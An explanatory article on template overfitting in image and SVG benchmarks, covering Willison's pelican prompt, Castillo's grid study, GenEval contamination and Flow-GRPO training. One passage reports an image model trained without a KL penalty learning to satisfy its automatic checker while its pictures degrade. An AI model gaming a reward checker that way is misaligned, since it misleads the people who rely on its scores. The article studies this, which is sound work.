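# Template-specific overfitting in generative benchmarks: when success on "X doing Y" does not carry over to negated, compound and multi-step prompts

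## What a prompt template is and what changing it can show

A generative model produces something new, such as a picture or a passage of text, in response to a written request called a prompt. People who test these models often reuse one sentence pattern, called a template, and change only its nouns. The gaps in a template are slots, and the words that go into them are fillers. For example, "a pelican riding a bicycle" fills the template "a [animal] riding a [vehicle]" with "pelican" and "bicycle". Templates save work because one pattern yields hundreds of prompts and the tester knows in advance what each picture should contain. The risk is template overfitting, which occurs when training improves a model's results on one template but improves them much less, or not at all, on prompts that put the same concepts into a different structure.

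### One sentence and its variants

A filler swap, such as changing "a pelican riding a bicycle" to "an otter riding a scooter", keeps the grammar and the rough layout of the picture, an animal on top of a vehicle. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. "A bicycle with a pelican riding it" reorders the nouns, but any drawing that satisfies the original prompt also satisfies this one.

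A structural variant keeps the pelican and the bicycle but changes what a reader has to work out from the sentence. "A bicycle riding a pelican" is about the smallest example, with the same five words as the original but the roles reversed. A system that registers only which words occur will draw the wrong scene.

Negated prompts need more care because a tester has to decide whether every named object must still appear. "A pelican not riding a bicycle" is true of a pelican asleep on a rock with no bicycle in sight. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, requires every named object to be present and applies the negation only to an attribute or a relation. Under that rule, a correct picture must include both the pelican and the bicycle, for example with the pelican standing next to it. The benchmark uses matched pairs, which are two prompts that are the same except for the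 feature under test, in this case whether the statement is positive or negated.

A compound prompt adds parts to the original scene, as in "a pelican riding a red bicycle behind two otters." One way to measure the addition is to count atoms, the checkable elements of a prompt (objects, attributes, counts and relations). "A pelican riding a bicycle" has three atoms (pelican, riding, bicycle), and the longer prompt has seven.

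A multi-step prompt gives instructions in order: "Draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Put a hat on the pelican. Now move the hat to the handlebars." The pelican is still riding the bicycle, but no single sentence describes the finished picture, and the model has to apply each step to the result of the previous one. A model that treats the prompt as a list of things to draw will leave the hat on the pelican's head or draw two hats.

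### Pixels and code

Two kinds of system draw these pelicans. A text-to-image model turns a prompt into a pixel image. A language model can draw by writing code, often in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. A browser then displays the picture. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, said in a talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, that text models shouldn't be able to draw anything, but they can write code, and SVG is code.

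The same bad picture can therefore have different causes. A language model may read the sentence correctly but choose coordinates that leave the pelican hovering beside the saddle, while an image model may draw the pelican well but miss the word "not". The two kinds of system also differ in overall performance. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) gave very hard prompts to more than 20 text-to-image models, and the best had a strict score of 23.9 out of 100. Coding models such as GPT-6 Astra followed the prompts more closely but made less attractive pictures. A finding about template training in one kind of system needs to be tested in the other before anyone applies it there.

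### The pelican prompt

Willison's test dates from 25 October 2024. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024) he gave the prompt as "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and reported running it on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He said he chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG file of a pelican on a bicycle was in circulation for the models to have absorbed in training. In the later talk he added that the task is difficult because most people cannot remember how a bicycle frame fits together, pelicans are hard to draw, and a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle.

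The argument from training data has weakened as the test has become famous. By November 2026, Willison's blog tag for the test covered 161 posts, many of them showing drawings by named models. Earlier that year, he wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that the prompt had outlived its usefulness as a benchmark, after a model that fits on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. Frontier models now draw both the pelican and the bicycle well, and some add props. Gemini 3.1 Pro put a fish in a basket on the handlebars, and Gemini 4 Carbon did the same months later. "A pelican riding a bicycle with no basket" would be a more informative prompt for these models than the original.

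Tom Gally widened the template by making the verb a slot too. As Willison described in *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (2025), Gally had Claude help write prompts of the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]" and ran 30 of them, including "an octopus operating a pipe organ", on nine models. The octopus prompt changes only the fillers in Gally's template but falls outside "a [animal] riding a [vehicle]", so a claim that a model has overfitted to a template needs to specify which template.

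In November 2025, Willison wrote a compound version for his newsletter *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*. It requires a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, visibly pedalling, with a large pouch and some sign of feathers, on a bicycle with spokes and a correctly shaped frame. He tried three models and judged that none accounted for the fact that this bird is not brown. The mistake seems to come from missing knowledge about the bird, since a model could parse every clause of the prompt perfectly and still get the colour wrong.

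### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a formal benchmark for image generation, has 553 prompts made by filling six templates at random.

| Category | Template | Prompts | Best score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a [object] | 80 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | 99 | 0.74 |
| Counting | a photo of [number] [object]s | 80 | 0.66 |
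| Colours | a photo of a [colour] [object] | 94 | 0.86 |
| Position | a photo of a [object A] [position] a [object B] | 100 | 0.15 |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B] | 100 | 0.35 |

The set of fillers is small. Object names come from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a photo collection used to train object detectors. There are 11 colours, three counts (2 to 4) and four positions (above, below, left and right). Each model makes four images per prompt, or 2,212 images in all. An object detector trained on COCO checks which objects are present, how many there are and where they are, and a second model, CLIP, identifies their colours. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. Each category's score is the share of its images that are correct, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores. *GenEval 2* (Kamath,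 Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed that these automatic verdicts now match human judgment less closely than they did at first.

None of the six templates contains a verb, a negation or an ordered step. The closest GenEval prompt to Willison's would be something like "a photo of a bird above a bicycle", so even a perfect GenEval score is not evidence that a model can depict riding or follow a prompt that negates it.

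### Four explanations for an uneven result

Suppose a model does well on a template but badly on some variant of it. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) lists several ways a fixed set of prompts can inflate a model's score: the prompts may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it for the benchmark, either deliberately or unintentionally. To interpret results on variants, it helps to sort these possibilities by how far the improvement extends beyond the original prompts.

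The narrowest possibility is that the model memorised the exact prompt and a good answer to it. It may instead have learned the template, so that it can draw any animal on any vehicle as long as the sentence keeps its usual form. Its developers may have trained it on the whole domain, such as SVG drawing, which improved its pelican drawings along with everything else. Finally, there may have been no special training, and the variant may be harder or need a skill the model never had.

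| Explanation | Filler swap | Paraphrase | Structural variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the exact prompt | Score falls | Score probably falls | Score falls, and the output may resemble the memorised picture |
| The model learned the template | Score holds | Score falls if the model learned the wording, holds if it learned the layout | Training brings little or no gain |
| Developers trained the whole domain | Score holds | Score holds | Training brings a gain wherever drawing was the obstacle |
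| The variant is harder | Score holds if the new objects are no harder to draw | Score holds | Score is low, even in models with no training on the template |

Memorisation is the easiest of these to catch. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued that a laboratory that trained on his prompt would get caught, because he would respond to any excellent pelican by asking for other creatures on other vehicles. He also quoted an OpenAI employee's denial that the company optimises for SVG art. His check would expose a memorised pelican but miss the broader kinds of training. Three months later, Google advertised the improved SVG animation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The head of its Gemini work posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates, as Willison reported in *Gemini 3.1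 Pro* (2026). That model passes the filler swap, but its results fit a learned template and a trained domain equally well, and every example in the video is still an animal on some means of transport. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) met the same limit with a grid of 48 animal-and-vehicle prompts, which could not distinguish a laboratory that had worked on SVG drawing as a whole from one whose model was simply good.

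Domain training is arguably no reason to distrust a result. If a model has learned to draw in SVG and can do so from unfamiliar sentences, its good drawing of a pelican is evidence of a real ability.

Paraphrases are harder to interpret than the table suggests, at least for image models. Many image systems use a language model to expand the prompt before generating the image, so the generator may never receive the tester's wording. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge GenEval images from Flux.1-dev, 73.1% were correct with the original prompts and 95.3% with expanded ones. Expansion adds detail, so it is more than a paraphrase, but a gap this large shows how much a score can depend on wording.

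Scores can drop steeply just because prompts get harder, without any overfitting. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath and colleagues used prompts of 3 to 10 atoms and counted a prompt as satisfied only when every atom was right. Human judges found that the best system, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Some of that gap comes from requiring every atom to be right. If each atom succeeded independently 85.3% of the time, a three-atom prompt would succeed about 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt about 20%. The leading models scored close to zero on the longest prompts, so accumulated chance errors don't explain the whole drop, but the rest need not come from overfitting either.

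### Why a failure on negation needs a comparison

If a model draws a good pelican riding a bicycle, then draws the same picture when asked for a pelican that is not riding, this doesn't show that it has merely learned the template, because it may well have a general weakness with negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compared positive and negated prompts in pairs that shared a random seed, across more than 900,000 images from three open models, and reports that the negated concept often appeared in the image anyway.

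GenEval's first results show more clearly that a model can do well on one template and badly on another without overfitting, because nobody could have tuned a model to the templates before they were published. The best models drew single objects correctly 98% of the time but got relative position right at most 15% of the time. Larger models were not clearly better at position either. Across three sizes of DeepFloyd's IF model, attribute binding rose from 14% to 35%, while position rose from 10% to 15%, then fell to 13%. Someone who saw only these scores later could easily have mistaken the gap for overfitting.

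Comparing scores over the course of training separates template overfitting from a failure to learn negation. In an invented example, a model satisfies 40% of its "riding" prompts and 15% of their negated partners, then 80% and 17% after further training. It gained 40 points on the template and 2 on negation, which is the pattern expected from template overfitting. A second model has the same final scores but never trained on the template, so it probably never learned to handle negation.

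Published comparisons of this kind tend to cover only part of the question. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found 7,000 image-text pairs in BLIP3o-60k, a popular training set of generated images, whose captions nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full set gave a GenEval score of 84.95. Without those pairs the score was 80.88, so about four points depended on the near-copies. This experiment isolates the cause of a gain but does not test whether the gain carries over to negated or multi-step prompts. *i1* (2026) comes closer. It cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on this set raised GenEval scores significantly but did not change scores on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks differ from GenEval in much more than sentence structure, so they are a loose substitute for matched pairs.

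Comparing different models takes less compute than retraining one, and outsiders can do it, but it works only if at least one of the models is known not to have been trained on the template. According to *i1*, fine-tuning on BLIP3o-60k is now common, so when several recent image models fail on the same prompt, the cause may be the prompt's difficulty or their shared training data.

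## Swapping the nouns while keeping the sentence

Simon Willison argues that his pelican prompt can be trusted because he expects that swapping its nouns would expose any laboratory that trains on it. Alongside that argument, he quoted a denial from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who had written "we do not hill climb on svg art". (Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a test.) The denial covers only OpenAI, but it would rule out practice on SVG drawing in general, not just on pelicans.

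Willison also argued that the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any secret training must have been going badly. That second argument no longer holds. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, published in September, Willison (2026) preferred every pelican from GPT-6 Astra to the best one from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Good pelicans are now common, so the case against secret training depends on the noun swap alone.

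### Two spot checks that disagree

Willison tried a swap himself in April 2026, after he preferred a pelican drawn on his laptop by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to one by Claude Opus 4.7. He was slightly suspicious of the result, so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because its code contained a cheerful comment about the flamingo's sunglasses (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*).

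A flamingo on a unicycle is still similar to the original prompt. Both birds have long necks and odd bills, and a unicycle has a wheel, spokes, saddle and pedals like a bicycle's, so training on the original would probably help with the flamingo too. Topfi, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, gave the same Qwen model a less similar prompt, a sloth riding a skateboard, and the result was barely recognisable as anything.

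Neither check is strong evidence. Each relies on a single drawing per model, and a model's drawings of the same prompt vary from run to run. There was also no baseline for how well a model with no practice at drawing pelicans would draw a sloth on a skateboard. Willison (2026) later described his own swaps as random spot checks, much less diligent than the study Dylan Castillo published that July.

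### Castillo's grid

Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* crossed eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) and kept Willison's wording almost unchanged. Seven models each drew each of the 48 combinations three times, which made 1,008 SVGs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each image from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings into one judge score. The experiment cost about $80.

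If a lab had trained on the benchmark, Castillo expected one or more of three signs: its pelicans would be too good, its bicycles would be too good, or its pelicans on bicycles would be better than expected from how well it drew each separately.

The raw rankings showed no advantage for pelicans, bicycles or the two together. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle drawings. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Castillo also looked through the images himself and found no model that drew pelicans on bicycles noticeably better than the other combinations.

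However, these rankings reflect how hard each subject is to draw as well as how much a model has trained on it. A lab could train a model on pelicans for months and the model could still draw cats better, because cats are easier. Wording can also distort the rankings. Planes came last partly because models often took "plane" in the geometrical sense and drew the animal standing on a flat surface. Castillo used a second model to list what each image contained, and it found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. He regretted not writing "airplane". Anyone who compared bicycles only with planes would have underestimated how badly the models draw bicycles.

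### Taking difficulty out of the scores

To separate training from difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, which finds the set of values that best accounts for all 1,008 scores at once. In words, his model is:

score = lab's general level + difficulty of the animal-vehicle pair + lab's pelican boost + lab's bicycle boost + lab's boost on the exact pair + noise

Each of the 48 pairs has its own difficulty term, which all seven labs share. If every lab draws pelicans on bicycles badly, that term is low and the bad drawings don't count against any one lab. The three boosts measure how far one lab differs from the average lab.

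In an invented example, the average lab scores 4.0 on most prompts and 3.4 on the pelican on a bicycle, which is 0.6 points lower. A stronger lab that scores 4.3 on most prompts should therefore get 3.7 on that pair, but it gets 4.2, which is 0.5 more than expected. Its pelicans on other vehicles score 0.1 above expectation, and so do its bicycles with other riders, which together account for 0.2 of the surplus. The remaining 0.3 is specific to the exact pair and would suggest memorisation.

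| Boost | Drawings per lab | Lowest estimate given | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 18 | -0.11 | +0.14 |
| Bicycle | 24 | -0.18 (Grok 4.5, p = 0.11) | +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, p = 0.022) |
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3 | not given | +0.35 (GLM-5.2, p = 0.12) |

A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true boost were zero. No pelican boost had a p-value below 0.25. Only Gemini's bicycle boost passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but Castillo ran 21 tests (three boosts for each of seven labs), so about one false positive was to be expected. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about two in three. A standard correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that. GLM-5.2's pair boost is the nearest thing to a sign of memorisation, and one of its three pelicans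 on bicycles had already stood out to Castillo, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Comparing each lab with the average would not reveal training that all seven labs had done to the same degree, because the shared difficulty term would absorb the improvement and every boost would come out near zero. The poor raw ranking and the broken bicycle frames suggest that any such training achieved little, but they can't rule it out.

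### How large a boost could go unnoticed

Castillo puts the average uncertainty at about 0.6 judge points either way. His p-values imply that this figure mainly describes the boosts on the exact pair. Gemini's bicycle boost, for instance, has an interval of only about 0.23 either way, because it is based on 24 images, while each pair boost is based on three.

With an interval that wide, a true boost of 0.6 points on the five-point scale for the exact pair would pass the 0.05 threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would require a boost of nearly 0.9 points. The study would therefore probably have detected a lab's improvement from middling to near-perfect pelicans on bicycles, but would more likely than not have missed a gain of half a point.

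Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many drawings, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. That would mean 12 drawings per prompt instead of three, or 4,032 SVGs, for around $320 at Castillo's prices. It would be cheaper to add drawings only for the prompt in question. Nine more pelicans on bicycles from each model, 63 drawings in all, would narrow the interval for the pair boost to about 0.4 either way, assuming that scores vary about as much on one prompt as on another. Narrowing it much further would require more drawings for the comparison prompts too.

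Extra drawings would not settle whether the judge is reliable. Castillo used only one judge and didn't check whether it gives the same image the same score twice. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the contestants, GPT-5.6 Terra. A general bias toward one lab's style is harmless here, because it raises scores across that lab's whole grid without changing the boosts. A judge that can't tell a good bicycle from a bad one would be a much bigger problem, since a real boost might not show up in the scores.

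### Which way the pelican faces

A memorised picture might be recognisable by its composition, whatever its quality. On Hacker News, OtherShrezzing complained that the models' pelicans all share one style, and Willison agreed that they tend to ride from left to right on red bicycles. Castillo's images support Willison's observation about direction. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, and no other combination in the grid faces the same way in every image.

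The neighbouring prompts make this much less striking. Of all 1,008 drawings, 60% face right, and the share rises to 81% for bicycles and 78% for pelicans. For pelicans on scooters, 20 of 21 drawings face right, and the count is the same for antelopes on scooters. Cyclists on Hacker News offered an ordinary explanation: people usually photograph a bicycle from the chain side, and from that side it faces right.

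Outside these 21 drawings, about 78% of bicycle drawings and 73% of pelican drawings face right. As a rough estimate, if the two tendencies simply add up, a pelican on a bicycle should face right about 87% of the time, and all 21 would do so by chance about 6% of the time. Drawings by the same model probably resemble one another, which makes that result more likely still. The pattern is therefore at most weak evidence of memorisation, and at least one later model breaks it. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026), the drawing from the model's lowest reasoning setting shows the bird riding left.

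Castillo also checked the props. Certain scene elements recur with pelicans on bicycles, but they also recur with combinations that nobody suspects a lab of training on. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

### Training that a noun swap can't detect

All 48 prompts have the same structure, an animal on a vehicle. Suppose a lab trained on thousands of such pictures with the nouns shuffled, and every cell of its grid rose by 0.8 points. The regression would add 0.8 to the lab's general level and leave all three boosts at zero, so the lab would simply look good at drawing. OtherShrezzing suspected that some data supplier sells this kind of training set. Willison replied that someone would have tipped him off by now, which is reasonable, but the grid can't confirm it.

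Training on SVG drawing as a whole would produce the same pattern. Castillo finds this explanation more plausible because Google does such training openly. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on about 95,000 captions of photographs and illustrations. They rewarded it for SVGs that rendered properly and matched the caption, as judged by an image-recognition model. Its score on their compound prompts rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. Such training isn't cheating on the pelican prompt, but it would very likely raise a lab's scores across the whole grid.

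One way to test for the effect of general SVG practice is to keep the prompt and change the drawing language. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) had eight open-weight language models draw 150 prompts in both SVG and a small drawing language invented for the study, which could not have been in the training data. They shrank all the pictures to the same 24-by-24 grid so that SVG's smoother rendering would not give it an advantage. SVG still scored 0.37 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale (95% interval 0.26 to 0.47), and every model did better with it.

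Nedungadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better in SVG because they had seen a lot of it. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from SVG's curves and ellipses, which the home-made language lacks. Either way, the method measures familiarity with a format, so a model that had practised animals on vehicles in SVG could show the same gap as one that had practised SVG of every kind.

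### Changing the verb as well

Unlike Castillo's prompts, Tom Gally's thirty change the verb as well as the nouns. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), the website where Gally displays the drawings, lists them all. A few stay close to riding, such as "a starfish driving a bulldozer" and "a sloth steering an excavator", but most need a different layout. A penguin juggling chainsaws requires several objects in the air, and an orchid supporting a pergola has to be underneath it. A model that had learned only to put an animal on top of a vehicle would fail at these.

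Swapping the nouns can't expose broader overfitting, because every prompt still has the form "X doing Y", with one subject, one verb and one object or kind of object. The subject is always a living thing and the object is always something people make, so a model never needs the word order to work out who is acting on what. "A lobster polishing a harp" has only one sensible reading even with the words shuffled. None of the thirty prompts contains a negation, a second clause or an ordered step.

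Some of the verbs are also easy to satisfy. In the first round of drawings Willison (2025) described for "butterfly inspecting a steam engine", the best, from Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, had a well-drawn engine with a butterfly hovering near the chimney. That is a fair picture of inspecting, but a model that ignored the verb would draw the same thing. Chen and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own results, where loose layouts were acceptable for verbs such as "watch" and "wear".

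Gally's site shows the pictures without scores, so it doesn't provide an estimate like the one from Castillo's regression, but it includes newer models than Castillo's grid. By September 2026, a second run had given the first ten prompts to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Scoring those drawings and comparing them with the same models' drawings of animals on vehicles would show whether any of the models does unusually well when the verb is "riding".

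### Structural tests of models that write SVG

To find out whether a language model has learned a template, a tester has to keep the same animals and vehicles but change the sentence structure. Researchers have given compound prompts to language models that draw in SVG. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 3,200 of them, which test whether a model gives each object the right colour, shape or texture, draws the right number of objects and positions them correctly. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, averaged 84.8 out of 100. Nedungadi and colleagues included 50 prompts for scenes with several elements. Neither set pairs its compound prompts with simple ones about the same objects, so a low score could come from the structure or from the objects.

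Willison's long prompt about a California brown pelican is closer to a structural variant of the original, but most of its additions describe the bird and the bicycle in more detail without changing the action.

There is even less evidence on negation. Neither of the two benchmarks has a category for it, and there appears to be no published test that asks language models for SVG drawings from matched positive and negated prompts. *NegT2IBench* covers eleven open-weight text-to-image models, whose results can't substitute for those of language models. A tester could run the same checks on rendered SVG drawings, but those checks rely on object detectors and depth estimators developed mainly for photographs, so the tester would first have to confirm that these tools can recognise a bird made of ellipses.

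## How training on a template raises the score

Most of the evidence comes from open image generators rather than language models that write SVG, because researchers can train an open model on a template and measure what changes. Outsiders can only infer what went into the training of a commercial language model. GenEval has become a common target for template training because it has fixed templates and an automatic checker.

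Two kinds of training raise a GenEval score. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on captioned pictures so that it produces similar pictures from similar captions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Fine-tuning on near-copies of the test

In *BLIP3-o*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that they built BLIP3o-60k, the training set that contains near-copies of GenEval's templates, because their image model still struggled with complex gestures, common objects such as fruit, landmarks and short written text after its main training. They had GPT-4o generate about 10,000 pairs of prompts and images for each weakness, and added prompts from two other collections to make the pictures more attractive. Their account of the dataset doesn't mention GenEval's templates.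 A request for pictures of common objects could produce captions like "a photo of a banana" by accident, so the near-copies don't prove that anyone was aiming at the benchmark.

The 7,000 near-copies make up about 12% of the set. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* gives scores for Harmon-1.5B, a small model that both interprets and generates images, before and after several kinds of training. The scores from before training help show how much the near-copies matter. DPG-Bench, the second benchmark, uses long, detailed prompts.

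| Further training | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.93 |
| Fine-tuning on MidjourneyV6, another image set | 74.76 | 80.89 |
| Fine-tuning on BLIP3o-60k without the near-copies | 80.88 | 85.24 |
| Fine-tuning on all of BLIP3o-60k | 84.95 | 85.19 |
| Reconstruction on BLIP3o-60k without the near-copies | 84.76 | 86.37 |
| Reconstruction on all of BLIP3o-60k | 85.21 | 86.50 |

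Fine-tuning on the full set raised the GenEval score by about 12 points. Removing the near-copies of GenEval prompts reduced the gain to about 8 points, so about a third of it depended on them. Removing them did not reduce the gain on DPG-Bench, which suggests that the other 53,000 pairs taught the model something general.

DPG-Bench is an imperfect control, though. Chen and colleagues asked people to compare BLIP3-o with Janus-Pro on about 1,000 DPG-Bench prompts. People judged that BLIP3-o followed the prompts better, but Janus-Pro had the higher DPG-Bench score. A real improvement could therefore fail to raise that score.

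The last two rows of the table suggest how the near-copies work. In reconstruction training, the model receives its own internal encoding of a picture instead of a caption, and learns to redraw the picture from it. Removing the near-copies lowered the score by only 0.45 points with this method, compared with 4.07 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods used the same pictures, so most of the benefit probably came from pairing the template's wording with suitable pictures. However, reconstruction had already reached 84.76 without the near-copies, so they had less room to raise the score.

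### Reinforcement learning with the checker as reward

Reinforcement learning needs no example pictures. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, with GenEval's style of automatic checking as the reward. They generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the objects were in a different order. The model therefore trained only on new prompts with the same form as the test prompts.

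Training repeats a loop of five steps:

1. The model draws a group of images for one prompt, 24 in the released version. It normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture every time, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh randomness at each step of the drawing process. This produces varied attempts and lets the program calculate how probable each step was. Training uses 10 drawing steps instead of the usual 40 to save time.
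2. An object detector scores each image. For a counting prompt, the reward is 1 minus the size of the error divided by the number requested, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward for the right objects and the rest only if the colour or position is right too.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an image is than the others for the same prompt.
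4. An update makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable and the steps that led to below-average images less probable. A cap limits how far one update can go.
5. A penalty, called the KL penalty, grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original model.

In an invented example, the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and a group of four images shows 4, 4, 3 and 2 giraffes. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.81. The advantages are about +0.9, +0.9, -0.3 and -1.5. The image with three giraffes is nearly right, but training still makes it less likely because its reward is below the group's average. If all four images had shown three giraffes, every reward would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

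This loop raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues had weighted the prompts toward the original model's weak categories, and those improved most. Position rose from 0.24 to 0.99, counting from 0.50 to 0.95 and attribute binding from 0.52 to 0.86. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a different kind of model, FUDOKI, which builds an image out of discrete tokens, and raised its GenEval score from 61% to 93%.

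### Better pictures and pictures that suit the checker

A program computes the reward, so the score can also rise when images satisfy the program without otherwise improving. The KL penalty limits this. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the model still reached 0.95 on GenEval, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the rating fell only to 4.01.

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found that the original model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy. GenEval's detector labels this a teddy bear, which is a separate class, so the image fails. The model trained with the penalty still draws the toy and fails. The model trained without it draws a purple animal and passes every time, but it also gives every picture the same pale background and gets "a white sandwich" right only 3% of the time, compared with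 84% for the model trained with the penalty.

The released Flow-GRPO model, which was trained with the penalty, kept about 85% of its gain, measured in log-odds of success, when *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested it with two other automatic judges. An image counted as a success only if both judges passed it. One judge uses the same colour classifier as the training reward, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

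### What carries over to other prompts

To test whether the gains hold when the objects change, Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts with 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. Its score on those 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and its position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84. Bhatnagar used everyday objects outside the 80 classes, such as crowns and sunflowers, which the checker used in training can't recognise. With one image per prompt, the original model got 67.1% of those prompts right and the trained model got 92.8%, so the model had clearly learned more than a list of objects.

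Larger numbers were harder for the model. After training on counts of two to four, its accuracy on counts of five and six, which it had not practised, rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so it still failed more than half the time.

There is also some evidence from prompts outside GenEval's templates. Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations:

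| Category | Original model | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position in two dimensions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Relations other than position | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

Two-dimensional position improved the most, and it also made up the largest share of the training prompts. Texture, which GenEval doesn't test, got slightly worse. The model evidently handles "left of" and "above" even in sentences that don't begin with "a photo of a".

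For a prompt like "a pelican riding a bicycle", the most relevant row is the one for relations other than position, which include actions such as wearing or watching, and its score hardly changed. But the four models with a score in that category all fall between 0.31 and 0.32. The measure barely separates good models from bad ones, so it can't show whether training on object placement helps a model draw one object acting on another.

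### Two counts in one prompt

Bhatnagar's study gives the clearest sign that training on a template can fail to improve results on prompts with a new structure. It compares the released Flow-GRPO model with best-of-N, a way to improve results that takes less compute. Best-of-N generates N images with the original model and keeps the one that a separate program, the picker, rates highest. In the main comparison, the picker was a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Bhatnagar asked it whether each image showed what the prompt described.

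The 398 test prompts keep GenEval's wording, but many combine its elements in ways that never occur in Flow-GRPO's training prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct images for these new combinations and, for comparison, for single counts of objects outside GenEval's 80 classes.

| Prompt type | Example | One image, original model | One image, trained model | Best of 16, original model |
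|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two counted classes | three books and four bottles | 9.9 | 16.1 | 35.4 |
| Count of five | five teddy bears | 12.0 | 54.0 | 38.8 |
| Three objects | one each of three different things | 74.3 | 82.9 | 91.5 |
| Three coloured objects | a red microwave, a brown broccoli, and an orange tennis racket | 15.1 | 46.0 | 24.7 |
| Colour and position | a green laptop left of a pink pizza | 14.2 | 73.4 | 34.6 |
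| One count, new objects | two to four of an unfamiliar thing | 48.1 | 91.8 | 79.5 |

Training added about 44 points when the prompt asked for one count of unfamiliar objects, but only 6 when it asked for two counts of familiar ones. On the two-count prompts, the best of 16 images from the original model did more than twice as well as one image from the trained model. Human labellers found nearly the same gap in a sample of the images, 36.7% against 18.3%, although with 60 prompts the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 32 points.

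This result shows that the original model could already draw a correct picture for at least a third of these prompts, and that training had not made it do so reliably. It isn't a fair comparison of methods, because generating sixteen images takes about 16 times as much compute as generating one.

Accumulated errors can't explain the result. The trained model gets a single GenEval count right about 95% of the time. If two counts succeeded independently, it would get both right about 90% of the time, far above the 16% it achieves. The same calculation for the original model predicts about 25%, and it gets 9.9%. Both models do worse on two counts than this calculation predicts, but the trained model falls much further short.

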